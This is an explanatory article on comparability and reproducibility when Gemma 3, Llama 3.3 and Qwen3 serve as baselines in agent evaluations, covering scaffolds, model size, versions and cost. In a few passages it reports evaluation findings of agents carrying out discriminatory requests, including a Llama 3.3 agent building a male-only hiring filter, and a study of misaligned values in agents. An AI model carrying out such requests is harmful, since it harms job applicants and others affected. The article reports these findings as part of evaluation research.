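# Gemma 3, Llama 3.3 and Qwen3 as baselines in agent evaluations: comparability and reproducibility

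## The three model families and how an agent evaluation works

Gemma 3, Llama 3.3 and Qwen3 are large language models released by Google, Meta and Alibaba respectively between December 2024 and April 2025. All three are open-weight, which means anyone can download and run their "weights", the trained parameters that determine how a model behaves. Researchers who test AI agents often include one or more of these models as a baseline, a model or system whose score is the point of comparison for a claim. For example, a paper might report that a new agent solves twice as many tasks as Qwen3, or that a commercial model resists an attack better than Llama 3.3 does.

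Claims like these need comparable scores, meaning that only the factor named in the claim accounts for the difference. They also need to be reproducible, so that another team can repeat the measurement and reach the same finding. Open weights let every team run the same model, but that isn't enough to meet either requirement, because the weights are only one part of what produces an agent's score. The other parts are easiest to see by following a single run.

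### One task from start to finish

An agent is a language model plus the software that lets it act over many steps. This software, called the scaffold (or "harness" in many papers), prompts the model, gives it tools, runs its tool calls and determines when the run ends.

Each task in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark, asks the model to fix a problem reported on GitHub, such as a Python library that crashes when it parses an empty date. The model receives the text of the report and the full repository as it stood just before the maintainers' fix, as Newell explains in a blog post on the benchmark's source code. It then has to produce a diff, a list of lines to change.

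The scaffold opens a copy of the repository in an isolated environment and assembles a list of messages, starting with general instructions and the bug report. It also sends descriptions of the available tools, such as those for running shell commands and editing files. A small program turns these into a single text, and a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, the words and word fragments that a model reads and writes.

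The model then generates its reply one token at a time. At each position it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software running the model picks one. A setting called temperature controls how the software picks. At 0 it takes the most probable token, and at higher values it is more likely to pick less probable ones. The Qwen team used temperatures of 0.6 and 0.7 in its tests, so two runs of the same task could proceed differently.

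The reply might contain a request to search the repository for the function that parses dates. The model has only produced text, so other software has to recognise the request, extract its arguments, run the search and append the result to the list of messages, which then goes back to the model. Schmid's *Google Gemma 3 Function Calling Example* shows a small version of this loop. The prompt defines a Python function that converts currencies, and the user asks what $200,000 is in euros. Gemma 3 27B writes a call to the function with the amount and the two currencies, the surrounding program returns 180000.0, and the model puts that number into a sentence. A software task may repeat the cycle dozens of times as the model reads a file, edits it, runs the tests and reads the error message.

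The conversation must fit in the context window, the maximum number of tokens the model can take in at once. Test logs and file listings fill it quickly, so many scaffolds shorten or drop older messages. The run ends when the model submits its change or reaches a limit on steps, tokens or time.

In SWE-bench Verified, the grader then applies the model's change and runs two groups of tests: those that failed before the maintainers' fix and should now pass, and those that already passed and should still pass. Only the final state of the code is graded, not how the model got there. The main result reported is usually pass@1, the probability that one attempt at a task succeeds, averaged over the tasks.

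Other benchmarks keep the same loop but change its parts. *Lumen-bench* (Bonás, Laitz and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models carry out unethical workplace requests, such as filtering out female job applicants. It gave every model the same 21 tool descriptions, answered tool calls with simulated replies, allowed at most five rounds and requested a temperature of 0 from all but two of the models. A separate language model then judged from the final text and tool calls whether the agent had done something harmful. Of 194,400 trials, 32 ended in malformed tool output, and the team excluded these from its rates instead of counting them as refusals. This choice hardly matters for 32 trials, but it could change the result considerably for a model that often produces malformed tool calls.

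### The three families

Llama 3.3 is a single model with 70 billion parameters. Gemma 3 and Qwen3 each come in several sizes, and the largest Qwen3 model has more than 300 times as many parameters as the smallest. Readers therefore learn very little from "We compared our agent with Qwen3" unless the paper also gives the model's size.

They should also state whether the model is dense or mixture-of-experts. A dense model uses all of its parameters for every token. A mixture-of-experts model contains many sub-networks ("experts") and sends each token through only a few of them. Qwen3's two mixture-of-experts models have 128 experts and activate eight per token. Qwen3-30B-A3B is named for its roughly 30 billion total parameters, of which about 3 billion are active at a time. Such a model needs enough memory for all its parameters, but it generates text with roughly as much computation as a much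 smaller dense model.

Qwen3 also has a thinking mode, in which the model writes out reasoning before it answers or acts. In the original April 2025 release, this mode is on by default and users can switch it off. Updated versions from July and August 2025 put the thinking and non-thinking modes into separate models.

The facts in the table come mainly from the developers: the Gemma Team's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), the Qwen Team's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), and Meta's model card, which NVIDIA's *llama-3.3-70b-instruct* page reproduces. The release dates for Gemma 3 and Qwen3 come from Farabet and Warkentin's *Introducing Gemma 3* (2025) and Qwen's code repository, respectively. Google later added the 270M size in its documentation.

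| | Gemma 3 | Llama 3.3 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Google DeepMind | Meta | Alibaba |
| Release | 12 March 2025 | 6 December 2024 | 29 April 2025 |
| Dense sizes | 1B, 4B, 12B, 27B; later 270M | 70B | 0.6B, 1.7B, 4B, 8B, 14B, 32B |
| Mixture-of-experts sizes | none | none | 30B-A3B, 235B-A22B |
| Input | Text and images (1B: text only) | Text | Text |
| Context window | 128K tokens (1B: 32K) | 128K tokens | 128K tokens (0.6B and 1.7B: 32K) |
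| Thinking mode | No | No | Yes |
| Licence | Google's Gemma terms | Llama 3.3 Community License | Apache 2.0 |
| Developer's account of tool use | Supports function calling | Reports a tool-use score; leaves integration to developers | Trained on multi-step tool use; recommends the Qwen-Agent software |

The context windows differ more than their stated sizes suggest. The Qwen team trained its models on sequences of up to 32,768 tokens and uses extension techniques at inference to reach 128K, so the usable window depends partly on the server's configuration. Gemma 3 27B accepts 128K tokens, but on RULER, a test of long-context abilities, Google measured its accuracy at 91.1% with 32K tokens and 66.0% with 128K. This drop would hurt performance in long agent runs.

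The developers' accounts of tool use differ a good deal. Farabet and Warkentin advertise function calling as a way to "build agentic experiences", but the main results in the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* include no tool-use benchmark. Tool use is also missing from the report's list of abilities targeted by reinforcement learning (training that rewards good outputs), which includes mathematics and multilingual skill. In *Function calling with Gemma*, Willison (2025) points out that Gemma 3 supports function calling only through prompting, with the user describing the format of a call, and that Google's documentation recommends two different ways to do this.

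Meta reports that Llama 3.3 scores 77.3 on version 2 of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), which tests whether a model calls the right functions with the right arguments. This is slightly below the older Llama 3.1 70B's score of 77.5. In its model card, Meta makes developers responsible for connecting the model to tools and tells them to add safeguards when they build agents.

Alibaba went furthest in training for tool use. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* describes a training stage in which the model went through complete multi-turn interactions with tools and learned from what the environment returned. The largest Qwen3 model scores 70.8 on BFCL in thinking mode. This score is not comparable to Llama's 77.3, because the Qwen team used a different version of the benchmark, version 3.

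The same report directly compares two of the families. With thinking off, Qwen3-14B scores 61.5 on BFCL version 3, Gemma 3 27B scores 59.1 and Qwen3-30B-A3B scores 58.6. But the test conditions differed, because the Qwen team ran its own models in the dedicated function-calling format. For some other models it took the higher of two published leaderboard scores, and for those not on the leaderboard it used a prompt-based format. Under these conditions, a gap of two or three points is weak evidence about which model is better with tools.

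Google's researchers declined to compare Gemma 3 directly with outside models on standard benchmarks, because running those models in Google's own setting "does not guarantee a fair comparison". They referred readers to third-party leaderboards instead.

### What has replaced them, and why they remain in use

As of December 2026, all three families have successors. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes dense models of up to 31B parameters and one mixture-of-experts model, 26B-A4B. Gemma 4 adds a thinking mode and dedicated markers for tool calls, and uses the Apache 2.0 licence. Alibaba has released Qwen 3.5 and later models. Meta followed Llama 3.3 with Llama 4, which includes two mixture-of-experts models, Scout (109B parameters) and Maverick (402B), each with 17B active parameters.

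For agents the distance between generations can be enormous. Google compared Gemma 3 27B with Gemma 4 on τ²-bench, in which an agent handles simulated customer-service conversations with the help of tools, and on a set of hard command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench:

| Test | Gemma 3 27B | Gemma 4 31B | Gemma 4 E2B (2.3B effective parameters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench, airline | 39.0 | 75.0 | 31.0 |
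| τ²-bench, retail | 6.6 | 86.4 | 34.6 |
| τ²-bench, telecom | 3.1 | 69.3 | 19.7 |
| Terminal-Bench Hard | 4.0 | 36.0 | 3.0 |

Gemma 3 27B falls well behind a Gemma 4 model with less than a tenth as many effective parameters on retail and telecom tasks, even though it came within a few points of Qwen3 on BFCL. Gemma 3 may write correct function calls but fail to complete long tasks, or its prompt-only tool format may have broken down over many turns. The results don't distinguish between these explanations, and Gemma 4 also had the advantage of thinking. But they do show that beating Gemma 3 27B would be a very low bar on some agent tasks.

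However, newer models are not always better at using tools. In the Qwen team's BFCL tests, Llama 4 Scout scored 45.4, while Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller and older model from the same company, scored 49.6.

Gemma 3 27B fell from ninth place in March 2025 to 157th by June 2026 on Chatbot Arena, where people vote between anonymous answers. The votes are about conversation rather than agent work, but the drop shows how much the field has advanced.

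Researchers still use the older models. In an October 2026 paper, Bonás and colleagues tested 30 models, including Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen3 and Gemma models as well as Qwen 3.5 and other recent releases. The paper's opening example is a Llama 3.3 agent that set up a male-only hiring filter when asked in four languages but refused in Spanish. Google used Gemma 3 27B as the reference point for Gemma 4.

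Part of the appeal is that Gemma 3 27B fits on one 80 GB graphics processor. It takes up 54 GB in its released 16-bit format, or about 73 GB with the working memory for a 32K-token context. Several of the leading open-weight models of mid-2026 have between 744 billion and 1.6 trillion parameters, and few university groups can run those themselves. This is a reason to use a small open model, but hardly a reason to choose Gemma 3 over Gemma 4 31B, whose weights take up 64 GB.

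Continuity is probably the better argument for using older models as baselines. Researchers can compare a new result for an old model with earlier papers on it, and downloaded weights stay available after a company retires its commercial models. Llama 3.3 is also useful because it is a dense 70B model, which Llama 4 does not include. These advantages don't make an old model a good stand-in for current open-weight models, and a paper that uses one that way makes a weaker claim than it may appear to.

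### SWE-bench Verified and its present standing

Much of the measured evidence on scaffolds, providers and repeated runs comes from SWE-bench Verified. The original SWE-bench has 2,294 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects, 850 of them from the web framework Django (Willison, 2026, *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*). In August 2024, OpenAI published the Verified version, which contains 500 of those tasks that human reviewers had checked. Tests that use this fixed list can still differ. According to its *SWE-bench Verified* page, the research group Epoch AI runs only the 484 tasks it could validate on its own infrastructure, and it substantially upgraded its scaffold in February 2026. It now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

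OpenAI stopped relying on the benchmark that same month. Its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) recommends SWE-bench Pro instead. The best score had risen slowly, from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tasks were causing the remaining failures. It audited 138 tasks, 27.6% of the set, that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least 59.4% of the audited tasks had faulty tests that rejected working solutions. OpenAI also found that models had been trained on some of the benchmark's tasks and their solutions, a problem known as contamination.

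The audit implies that about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark, are faulty. If no legitimate solution could pass any of them, the highest legitimate score would be around 84%, barely above the record at the time. This estimate is rough because some of the 82 may be passable with luck, and the 362 tasks outside the audit may also have faults. Their fault rate is probably lower, since OpenAI chose tasks for the audit that were difficult for o3.

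Faulty tests matter less the further a model scores below the ceiling, because they mostly make the same tasks unsolvable for every model. For the three older families, contamination is the more serious worry when a study compares different models. The fixes were in public repositories before any of these models came out, and each developer filtered its training data differently. The Gemma team removed known evaluation sets from its data but still warned that a risk of contamination remained.

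Memorisation is less of a problem when a study keeps the model fixed and changes only the scaffold or the provider, because the model has memorised the same answers in both conditions. The comparison could still mislead if one scaffold makes those answers easier to recall. Even so, SWE-bench Verified remains useful for studying how the set-up affects a score, although it has been retired as a measure of frontier progress.

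## What a baseline is for, and how to match models by size and architecture

The claim a baseline is meant to support determines what a fair comparison must hold constant. A study of scaffolds should keep the model fixed, while a study that ranks models has to vary it.

Two scores can be comparable for one claim but not for another. *AgentGym2* (Xi, Yang et al., 2026) tested 15 models on 437 tasks, such as cleaning a dataset or finding and using an online tool. Averaged over three attempts per task, Qwen3-32B with thinking off succeeded 6.6% of the time, and Nex-N1-32B succeeded 15.7% of the time. A group called Nex-AGI built Nex-N1-32B by training Qwen3-32B further for agent work. The scores are comparable for the claim that this further training helped, but they are poor evidence about whether Nex-AGI is better than Alibaba at building models, since Nex-AGI started from Alibaba's weights.

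The two conditions don't have to match in every respect. If a difference favours the baseline and the new system still wins, the claim is stronger. For example, Nex-N1-32B ran without thinking and scored more than twice the 7.4% that Qwen3-32B scored with thinking on, the baseline's better mode.

### Controls, starting checkpoints and table rows

The simplest baseline is the same model without the new method. *Scaling Small Agents Through Strategy Auctions* (Alazraki, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tests SALE, a system in which four sizes of Qwen3 each submit a short plan for a task, and the model whose plan best balances expected value and cost gets the task. The baseline was the largest of the four, Qwen3-32B, doing every task alone. SALE's success rate was 3.5% higher on search tasks and 2.7% higher on coding tasks.

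A gain like this can be attributed to the method only if the control has the same tools, settings and tasks, and a comparable budget. Many agent methods make extra attempts or write more tokens, and a control with the same budget might improve just as much. A larger budget doesn't explain SALE's gain, since SALE cost 35% less overall than using the largest agent for everything.

A control can also differ from the treatment in so many ways that comparing them can't test the idea behind the treatment. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Harness Leverage Across Model Size*, compared their own scaffold, Mingbird, with four others on models of 0.75B to 4.7B parameters. Mingbird doesn't let a model finish until its work passes automatic checks, and it had the highest average score at every model size. But when Wang and Huang switched off only the checks, the score did not clearly change at any size. The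 comparison with other scaffolds showed that Mingbird worked as a whole, but testing the checks required comparing Mingbird with and without them.

Almost any model can serve as a control, including an old one such as Gemma 3 27B, as long as the claim is about that model. The size of a method's gain may not carry over to other models, because a weak model may have more room to improve or may be too weak to benefit. A poorly configured model will make almost any method look good.

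The natural baseline for a fine-tuned model is the checkpoint from which training started, such as Qwen3-32B for the coding agent DeepSWE-preview. Both models should run in the same scaffold, but if the developers also used that scaffold for training, part of the gain may come from the fine-tuned model's practice with its tools. Testing both models in a second scaffold, unfamiliar to both, would help show how much. Comparing the fine-tuned model only with a model from another family is much less informative. If a fine-tuned Qwen3-32B beats Llama 3.3 70B, for example, Qwen3-32B may already have been ahead before the fine-tuning.

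A table of models ranks them, with each baseline as one row. *Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer Support Skills* (Laskar, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models this way, with the same instructions and tools for every model and Gemma 4 31B playing the customer throughout. This shows which model did better in that set-up, but not why.

If models run under different conditions, even their ranking reflects how they were served as well as their weights. *The Shadow Self* (2026), a study of misaligned values in agents, ran Llama 3.1 on Amazon's cloud service but Gemma 3 and Qwen3 on another provider, Together AI. The five open-weight models in *ToolTurns* (2026), a benchmark of agents in multi-turn conversations, ran in five different number formats.

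### Three families as a stand-in for open models

Some papers use a few models to represent open-weight models in general, for example to claim that open models lag behind commercial ones. This is the hardest use of a baseline to justify, because the chosen models have to be representative of all open-weight models, and researchers rarely choose them with that in mind.

*TimeWarp* (2026), a benchmark for web agents, is unusually open about how its team chose models. The team found that Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 were the most popular open models in earlier benchmarks. It chose Qwen3 as the stronger successor to Qwen 2.5 and added Gemma 3 for its results on agentic and visual benchmarks. Using popularity as a guide makes a paper easier to compare with earlier work, but it also means that a model family popular in one set of benchmarks is more likely to be used in the next.

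Choosing models for convenience is understandable, but it also excludes the largest and most unusual ones. *Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark* (Roig, 2025) presents the Kamiwaza Agentic Merit Index (KAMI), which tests routine office work with files, spreadsheets and databases. Roig left out DeepSeek's models and Llama 3.1 405B because they were slow to run, and OpenAI's gpt-oss because its message format required changes to the testing software.

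The choice of which open-weight model to use as a baseline can change a paper's main result. In tests by Xi and colleagues, GPT-5 scored 46.2%, which put it 40 percentage points ahead of Qwen3-32B, 32 ahead of Qwen3-235B-A22B, 24 ahead of DeepSeek-V3.1 and 14 ahead of Nex-N1-671B.

On other tasks the choice matters much less. *How Much Weight Can Your LLM Bench?* (2026) tests agents on reading and editing the weights of language models. All its open-weight models scored between 4.1 and 8.9 on an index where OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol scored 51.0. Researchers can only find out how much the choice matters by testing several open models.

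Three developers would be a small sample even if researchers chose them at random. If three randomly chosen families all had the same weakness, the true share of families with that weakness could still be as low as 37%, because three draws would then all show it about 5% of the time (0.37³ ≈ 0.05). Adding more sizes from one family helps little. *The Shadow Self* includes eight Qwen3 models, but Alibaba trained them on the same data and used the larger ones to teach the smaller ones, so they are far from eight independent observations.

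One model is enough to show that an open-weight model can do something, but showing that open models can't do it requires testing the strongest ones available. As of December 2026, those don't include any Gemma 3, Llama 3.3 or Qwen3 model.

A finding about a method also becomes more credible each time it holds for another model family. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) reports that agents working through a command line outperform agents that use a web browser or a set of prepared tools. The team repeated the test with Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.6 27B, and command-line agents came first in all six combinations of model and software platform. With Gemma 4, command-line agents completed 46.1% of tasks, web agents 25.0% and tool-using agents 23.4%. The order of the other two approaches varied, with tool-using agents ahead of web agents in three of the six combinations. This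 is good evidence that the main result isn't limited to commercial models, although both open models are dense and of similar size.

### What "the same size" can mean

Researchers often pick baselines "of similar size" to their own model. For dense models, the meaning of this is fairly clear, because the parameter count determines both the memory a model needs and the computation it performs for each token. In mixture-of-experts models, the total parameter count doesn't determine the computation per token, because each token uses only some of the parameters.

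In the usual 16-bit format, each parameter takes 2 bytes, so 32 billion parameters need 64 GB. Generating a token takes about two operations per active parameter, one multiplication and one addition. This estimate leaves out attention, which relates each token to the earlier text and takes more computation as the context gets longer.

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Memory for weights | Operations per token |
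|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 27B | 27B | 54 GB | 54 billion |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 30B | 3B | 60 GB | 6 billion |
| Qwen3-32B | 32B | 32B | 64 GB | 64 billion |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 70B | 70B | 140 GB | 140 billion |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 235B | 22B | 470 GB | 44 billion |

Qwen3-235B-A22B needs about a fifth less computation per token than Gemma 3 27B, but almost nine times as much memory. Qwen3-30B-A3B and Qwen3-32B have nearly the same total number of parameters, but Qwen3-30B-A3B does less than a tenth of the computation per token. Of the four other models in the table, only Qwen3-32B is close to Gemma 3 27B in both memory and computation.

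The sizes in model names are also rounded. Wang and Huang read the parameter counts from the model files and found that a Qwen3.5 model labeled "4b" has 4.7 billion parameters, 17% more than the labeled size. The rounding matters most when comparing small models.

Agents need memory beyond the weights. For every token in the conversation, the model stores intermediate results, called keys and values, so that it doesn't have to compute them again. The size of this "KV cache" per token is:

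2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × bytes per number

The factor of 2 is there because the model stores both a key and a value. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* lists 64 layers and 8 key-value heads for Qwen3-32B. With 128 numbers per head and 2 bytes per number, the cache takes up about 262 KB per token, or 8.6 GB for a 32K-token context and 34 GB for 128K. Qwen3-32B therefore fits on a single 80 GB graphics processor for a 32K-token run, but not for a 128K-token one. Each conversation needs its own cache, so running several tasks at once multiplies the cache memory required.

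A larger model can need a smaller cache. Qwen3-235B-A22B has 94 layers but only 4 key-value heads, so with the same head size it uses about a quarter less cache per token than Qwen3-32B. According to the *Gemma 3 Technical Report*, five of every six layers in Gemma 3 attend to only the last 1,024 tokens, which saves memory because the cache for those layers stops growing early in a long run.

A model that fits in a machine's memory for chat may not fit for agent work. OpenAI says its open-weight model gpt-oss-20b requires only 16 GB of memory, but *In harmony with gpt-oss* (Mavrin, 2026) points out that this is too little for coding agents, which need contexts of 128K tokens or more and have to keep the cache between turns. Shortening the context to save memory may change how the baseline performs, so papers should report the context length they used.

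The amount of text a model writes can matter more than its size. In Roig's tests, Qwen3-4B wrote about 13,000 tokens per task with thinking on, while Qwen3-32B wrote 468 with thinking off. The small model needs an eighth of the computation per token but wrote 28 times as many tokens, so generating its output took about 3.5 times as much computation. It also took about 300 seconds per task instead of 30 and was less accurate (50.5% compared with 61.6%). Reading the input takes more computation for the larger model, so the 4B model might still use less overall, but by less than the parameter counts suggest.

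### Why gaps between families are hard to explain

Suppose Qwen3-32B beats Gemma 3 27B on an agent task. These models are about as close a match as the three families offer, since both are dense, they are similar in size and they were released seven weeks apart. But Alibaba trained Qwen3 on 36 trillion tokens, while Google trained Gemma 3 27B on 14 trillion. The companies also used different data and post-training, the later stages that teach a model to follow instructions and use tools. Any of these differences could explain the gap.

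Some of the difference exists before post-training. Alibaba ran the base versions of Qwen3-32B and Gemma 3 27B through the same tests, and on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, Qwen scored 65.5 and Gemma scored 52.9. A comparison with Llama 3.3 70B is even harder to interpret, because Llama has more than twice as many parameters as either model and came out months earlier.

Better data and training can make up for a large difference in size. On *EEGAgentBench* (2026), which tests agents on analysing recordings of brain activity, Qwen 3.6 27B scored 0.433, Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.429, and two models with around a trillion parameters or more scored 0.439 and 0.445. In the customer-support tests by Laskar and colleagues, Qwen3.5-9B passed 21.6% of conversations on average and the older Qwen3-14B passed 14.4%. All five language models used as judges ranked the smaller model higher. Qwen3.5-4B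 matched Qwen3-14B with less than a third of the parameters.

Wang and Huang report a more extreme case, in which a dense 4.7B Qwen3.5 model outscored Ornith 1.5, a mixture-of-experts model with 35.5B parameters, on the same 18 tasks. They concluded that parameter count does not rank models from different families by ability. The evidence supports this conclusion, so researchers can't attribute a gap between Gemma, Llama and Qwen models to scale or architecture just because those are the differences they list.

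### What comparisons within one family show

Comparing sizes within a family removes many of these differences. Qwen3 is the obvious choice, since it has the most sizes.

Alazraki and colleagues tested the 4B, 8B, 14B and 32B models on 753 search and coding tasks, grouped by how long human experts took to solve them. On tasks that took experts six seconds or less, the 4B model achieved 87% of the 32B model's success rate in search and 92% in coding. On tasks that took between 12.5 minutes and an hour, those figures fell to 25% and 17%. A small model that comes close to a large one on an easy benchmark can therefore fall far behind it on a hard one.

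Roig tested more of the family on KAMI. The benchmark has 19 question templates, each filled in 30 times with random values to make memorised answers useless. Most models ran the full set eight times. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, and the last column is for the non-thinking models from the mid-2025 update.

| Model | Original, thinking off | Original, thinking on | 2025 update |
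|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 37.8 | 50.5 | 59.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 49.1 | 62.5 | Not tested |
| Qwen3-14B | 58.7 | 69.1 | Not tested |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 58.1 | 72.7 | 69.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 61.6 | 67.6 | Not tested |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 67.7 | Not tested | 88.4 |

With thinking off, the original models improve with size, and most of the gain comes by 14B. But thinking mode and the update matter just as much as size. Turning thinking on adds 6 to 15 points. The update added 21 points to the 235B model, more than the 19-point gap between the original 8B and 235B models.

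In a study that mixes versions, the effect of an update can therefore look like an effect of scale. Xi and colleagues report that performance rises with size in Qwen3, from 4.1% for the 8B model to 6.6% for 32B and 14.0% for 235B. However, their 235B model was the only one of the three that was an updated version, and the only one with a mixture-of-experts architecture. The rise from 8B to 32B is better evidence for an effect of scale, but it is 2.5 percentage points, compared with 7.4 from 32B to 235B.

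KAMI also has weaknesses. Roig works for Kamiwaza AI, a vendor of AI software for businesses, which has no model in the ranking but has an interest in showing that standard benchmarks mislead its customers. Roig used different versions of the inference software for different models. The reported error margins, mostly one or two points either way, cover only repeated runs of the same 19 templates, so a different set of office tasks could change the scores by more than these margins.

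Roig also goes further than the data in concluding that the 14B model is decidedly better than the 32B model in both Qwen generations. This is true of Qwen2.5, where the 14B model scored 66.6% and the 32B model 55.9%. In Qwen3, the 32B model scored higher with thinking off, and the error margins overlap with thinking on.

The effect of size depends heavily on the test. On version 3 of the BFCL function-calling benchmark, Alibaba's own results with thinking on barely change with size: 70.4 for Qwen3-14B, 70.3 for Qwen3-32B and 70.8 for the 235B model. This fits the finding by Alazraki and colleagues that size matters most on long tasks, since much of BFCL consists of short exchanges. Models matched by BFCL score could still perform very differently on long agent tasks.

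Even within a family, models can differ in training method as well as size. Alibaba put Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-235B-A22B through four stages of post-training. It produced the 30B-A3B model and all the dense models up to 14B by distillation, training them to imitate the larger ones. Following earlier work, Alazraki and colleagues describe their four Qwen3 sizes as a matched set, but the training method also changes between 14B and 32B.

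Gemma 3 has a similar problem, because Google trained the 1B model on 2 trillion tokens, the 4B on 4 trillion, the 12B on 12 trillion and the 27B on 14 trillion. Llama 3.3 comes in only one size, so it allows no comparison between sizes.

Results from a single family also don't settle how to match a mixture-of-experts model with a dense one. On KAMI, Qwen3-30B-A3B did about as well as the dense 14B model with thinking off but beat the dense 32B model with thinking on. *Scaling Agents via Continual Pre-training* (2025) applied one agent-training recipe to several sizes and measured 32.7% average accuracy for a 4B model and 48.9% for a 30B-A3B model, which uses about 3 billion parameters per token. If only active parameters mattered, the 4B model should have done at least as well.

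Other evidence favours dense models. *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (2026) compared four Qwen3.5 models on six of its easier tasks, running each model three times per task. The dense 27B model succeeded in 17 of 18 runs. The 35B-A3B model succeeded in 13, about the same as the dense 4B (14) and 9B (12) models. With so few runs, even the gap between 17 and 13 could be due to chance.

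*OSWorld-Pro* (2026), a benchmark in which agents operate a computer, found a larger gap in the opposite direction. Qwen 3.8 Flash Next, with 125B parameters, completed 55.1% of tasks, while the dense Qwen 3.8 27B completed 32.1%. The paper acknowledges that the difference in architecture might explain part of the gap. No reliable formula converts a mixture-of-experts model's size into an equivalent dense size, so papers should report both total and active parameters.

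### Reporting cost instead of size

One way around these problems is to compare models by cost per task. Commercial developers rarely publish parameter counts, so GPT-5 and Qwen3 can be compared on cost but not on size. Cost per task also reflects how much text each model generates, whether it reasons before answering and how many steps it takes.

Alazraki and colleagues calculated prices of $0.05 per million tokens for Qwen3-4B and $0.36 for Qwen3-32B, based on published rates and an average of four input tokens per output token. In their tests, larger models offset their higher price by using fewer tokens only on easy tasks. On many long tasks, they used at least as many tokens as the small models.

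Cost can also reveal a trade-off that success rates don't show. In *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation*, tool-using agents were the cheapest option in every comparison with the two open models, costing less than a cent per task with Gemma 4 31B, but command-line agents succeeded more often.

The main objection is that prices, unlike parameter counts, change. Providers charge different amounts for the same open-weight model and may change their rates after a paper comes out. SALE's 35% saving, for example, depends on the price of Qwen3-32B relative to the smaller models. If the 32B model became cheaper and the others didn't, the saving would shrink even if the agents behaved as before.

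Some models have no price, and *How Much Weight Can Your LLM Bench?* had to leave one out of its cost comparison for this reason. The team ran the open models on its own graphics processors, so their running times depended on that hardware and are not a neutral substitute for price.

These are good reasons to publish more than the total cost. If a paper also gives the input, cached input and output tokens per task, along with the prices and the date, readers can recalculate the cost whenever prices change. Token counts stay useful much longer than a dollar figure, though they aren't perfectly comparable between families because each uses its own tokenizer. Gemma 3's has a vocabulary of about 262,000 tokens and Qwen3's about 152,000, so the same file can have a different token count for each model.

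Parameter counts are still useful alongside cost. A team with one 80 GB processor needs to know which models fit on it with a long context, so a fair baseline for that team has the same memory requirement. A team that pays for an API can ignore memory and should match models by cost per task. A paper about the effect of scale needs models from one family and one release, with the same training recipe as far as anyone can check from the developer's documents.

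## Model versions and how they change after release

Matching models by size works only if each name refers to one specific model, and many names don't. In 2025 Alibaba released three sets of weights, all the same size, that a paper might call "Qwen3-235B-A22B". On one customer-service test, the scores under this name range from 40.4 to 74.6.

A name can leave four things open:

| Term | Meaning | How it can change while the name stays the same |
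|---|---|---|
| Release | A group of models that a developer publishes under one family name | The developer publishes an update under the same family name |
| Checkpoint | One specific set of trained weights | The developer trains new weights for the same size |
| Revision | One specific state of a model's online repository, including its weights, settings and chat template | Someone edits a file in the repository |
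| Alias | A name that a provider or download service links to a model | The service links the name to a different model |

The chat template is the small program that assembles the model's input text.

### The July 2025 split in Qwen3

When Qwen announced Qwen3 in April 2025, it presented the switchable thinking mode as a key feature. Users could turn thinking off with a software setting or by adding "/no_think" to a message. Even with thinking off, Qwen3-8B still wrote reasoning words such as "wait" in some answers.

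In July 2025, Alibaba replaced this design with Instruct-2507, which runs only in non-thinking mode, and Thinking-2507, which runs only in thinking mode (the suffix gives the year and month). The Qwen team attributed the change to community feedback and further research, and Willison (2025), in *Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking-2507*, called it a reversal. Alibaba also began to call the April release "Qwen3-2504", so "Qwen3" in an older paper and "Qwen3-2504" in a newer one can mean the same model.

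The update covered only three of the eight sizes, according to the release dates that Qwen lists:

| Size | Instruct-2507 | Thinking-2507 |
|---|---|---|
| 235B-A22B | 21 July 2025 | 25 July 2025 |
| 30B-A3B | 30 July 2025 | 31 July 2025 |
| 4B | 6 August 2025 | 6 August 2025 |
| 0.6B, 1.7B, 8B, 14B, 32B | None | None |

"Qwen3-32B" refers to one official set of post-trained weights, while "Qwen3-4B" could mean any of three. The context window can help identify the version. Alibaba trained the updated models on sequences of up to 262,144 tokens, eight times as long as before, so a paper that reports a native window of that length must have used the update. The architecture doesn't help, because the updated 235B models have the same number of layers and experts as the original.

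The model cards for Qwen's Instruct-2507 and Thinking-2507 compare each 235B model with the April version in the same mode on BFCL version 3, τ-bench and its successor, τ²-bench.

| Test | April, thinking off | Instruct-2507 | April, thinking on | Thinking-2507 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL version 3 | 68.0 | 70.9 | 70.8 | 71.9 |
| τ-bench, retail | 65.2 | 71.3 | 54.8 | 67.8 |
| τ-bench, airline | 32.0 | 44.0 | 26.0 | 46.0 |
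| τ²-bench, retail | 64.9 | 74.6 | 40.4 | 71.9 |
| τ²-bench, airline | 36.0 | 50.0 | 30.0 | 58.0 |
| τ²-bench, telecom | 24.6 | 32.5 | 21.9 | 45.6 |

The update barely changed the BFCL scores but raised scores on the customer-service tests by as much as 31.5 points. Evaluators using only BFCL would therefore miss most of the difference between the versions, as they would with the difference between model sizes.

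The effect of thinking also changed. In the April model, turning thinking on lowered the score on all five customer-service tests, by 24.5 points on τ²-bench retail. After the July update, the thinking model scored higher than the non-thinking model on three of the five. A paper from June 2025 could have correctly reported that thinking hurts Qwen3-235B-A22B as a customer-service agent, but the finding would have been mostly wrong for the models released a month later. The effect of thinking is also harder to isolate in the July models, because Instruct-2507 and Thinking-2507 differ in their training as well, while the two April modes shared the same weights.

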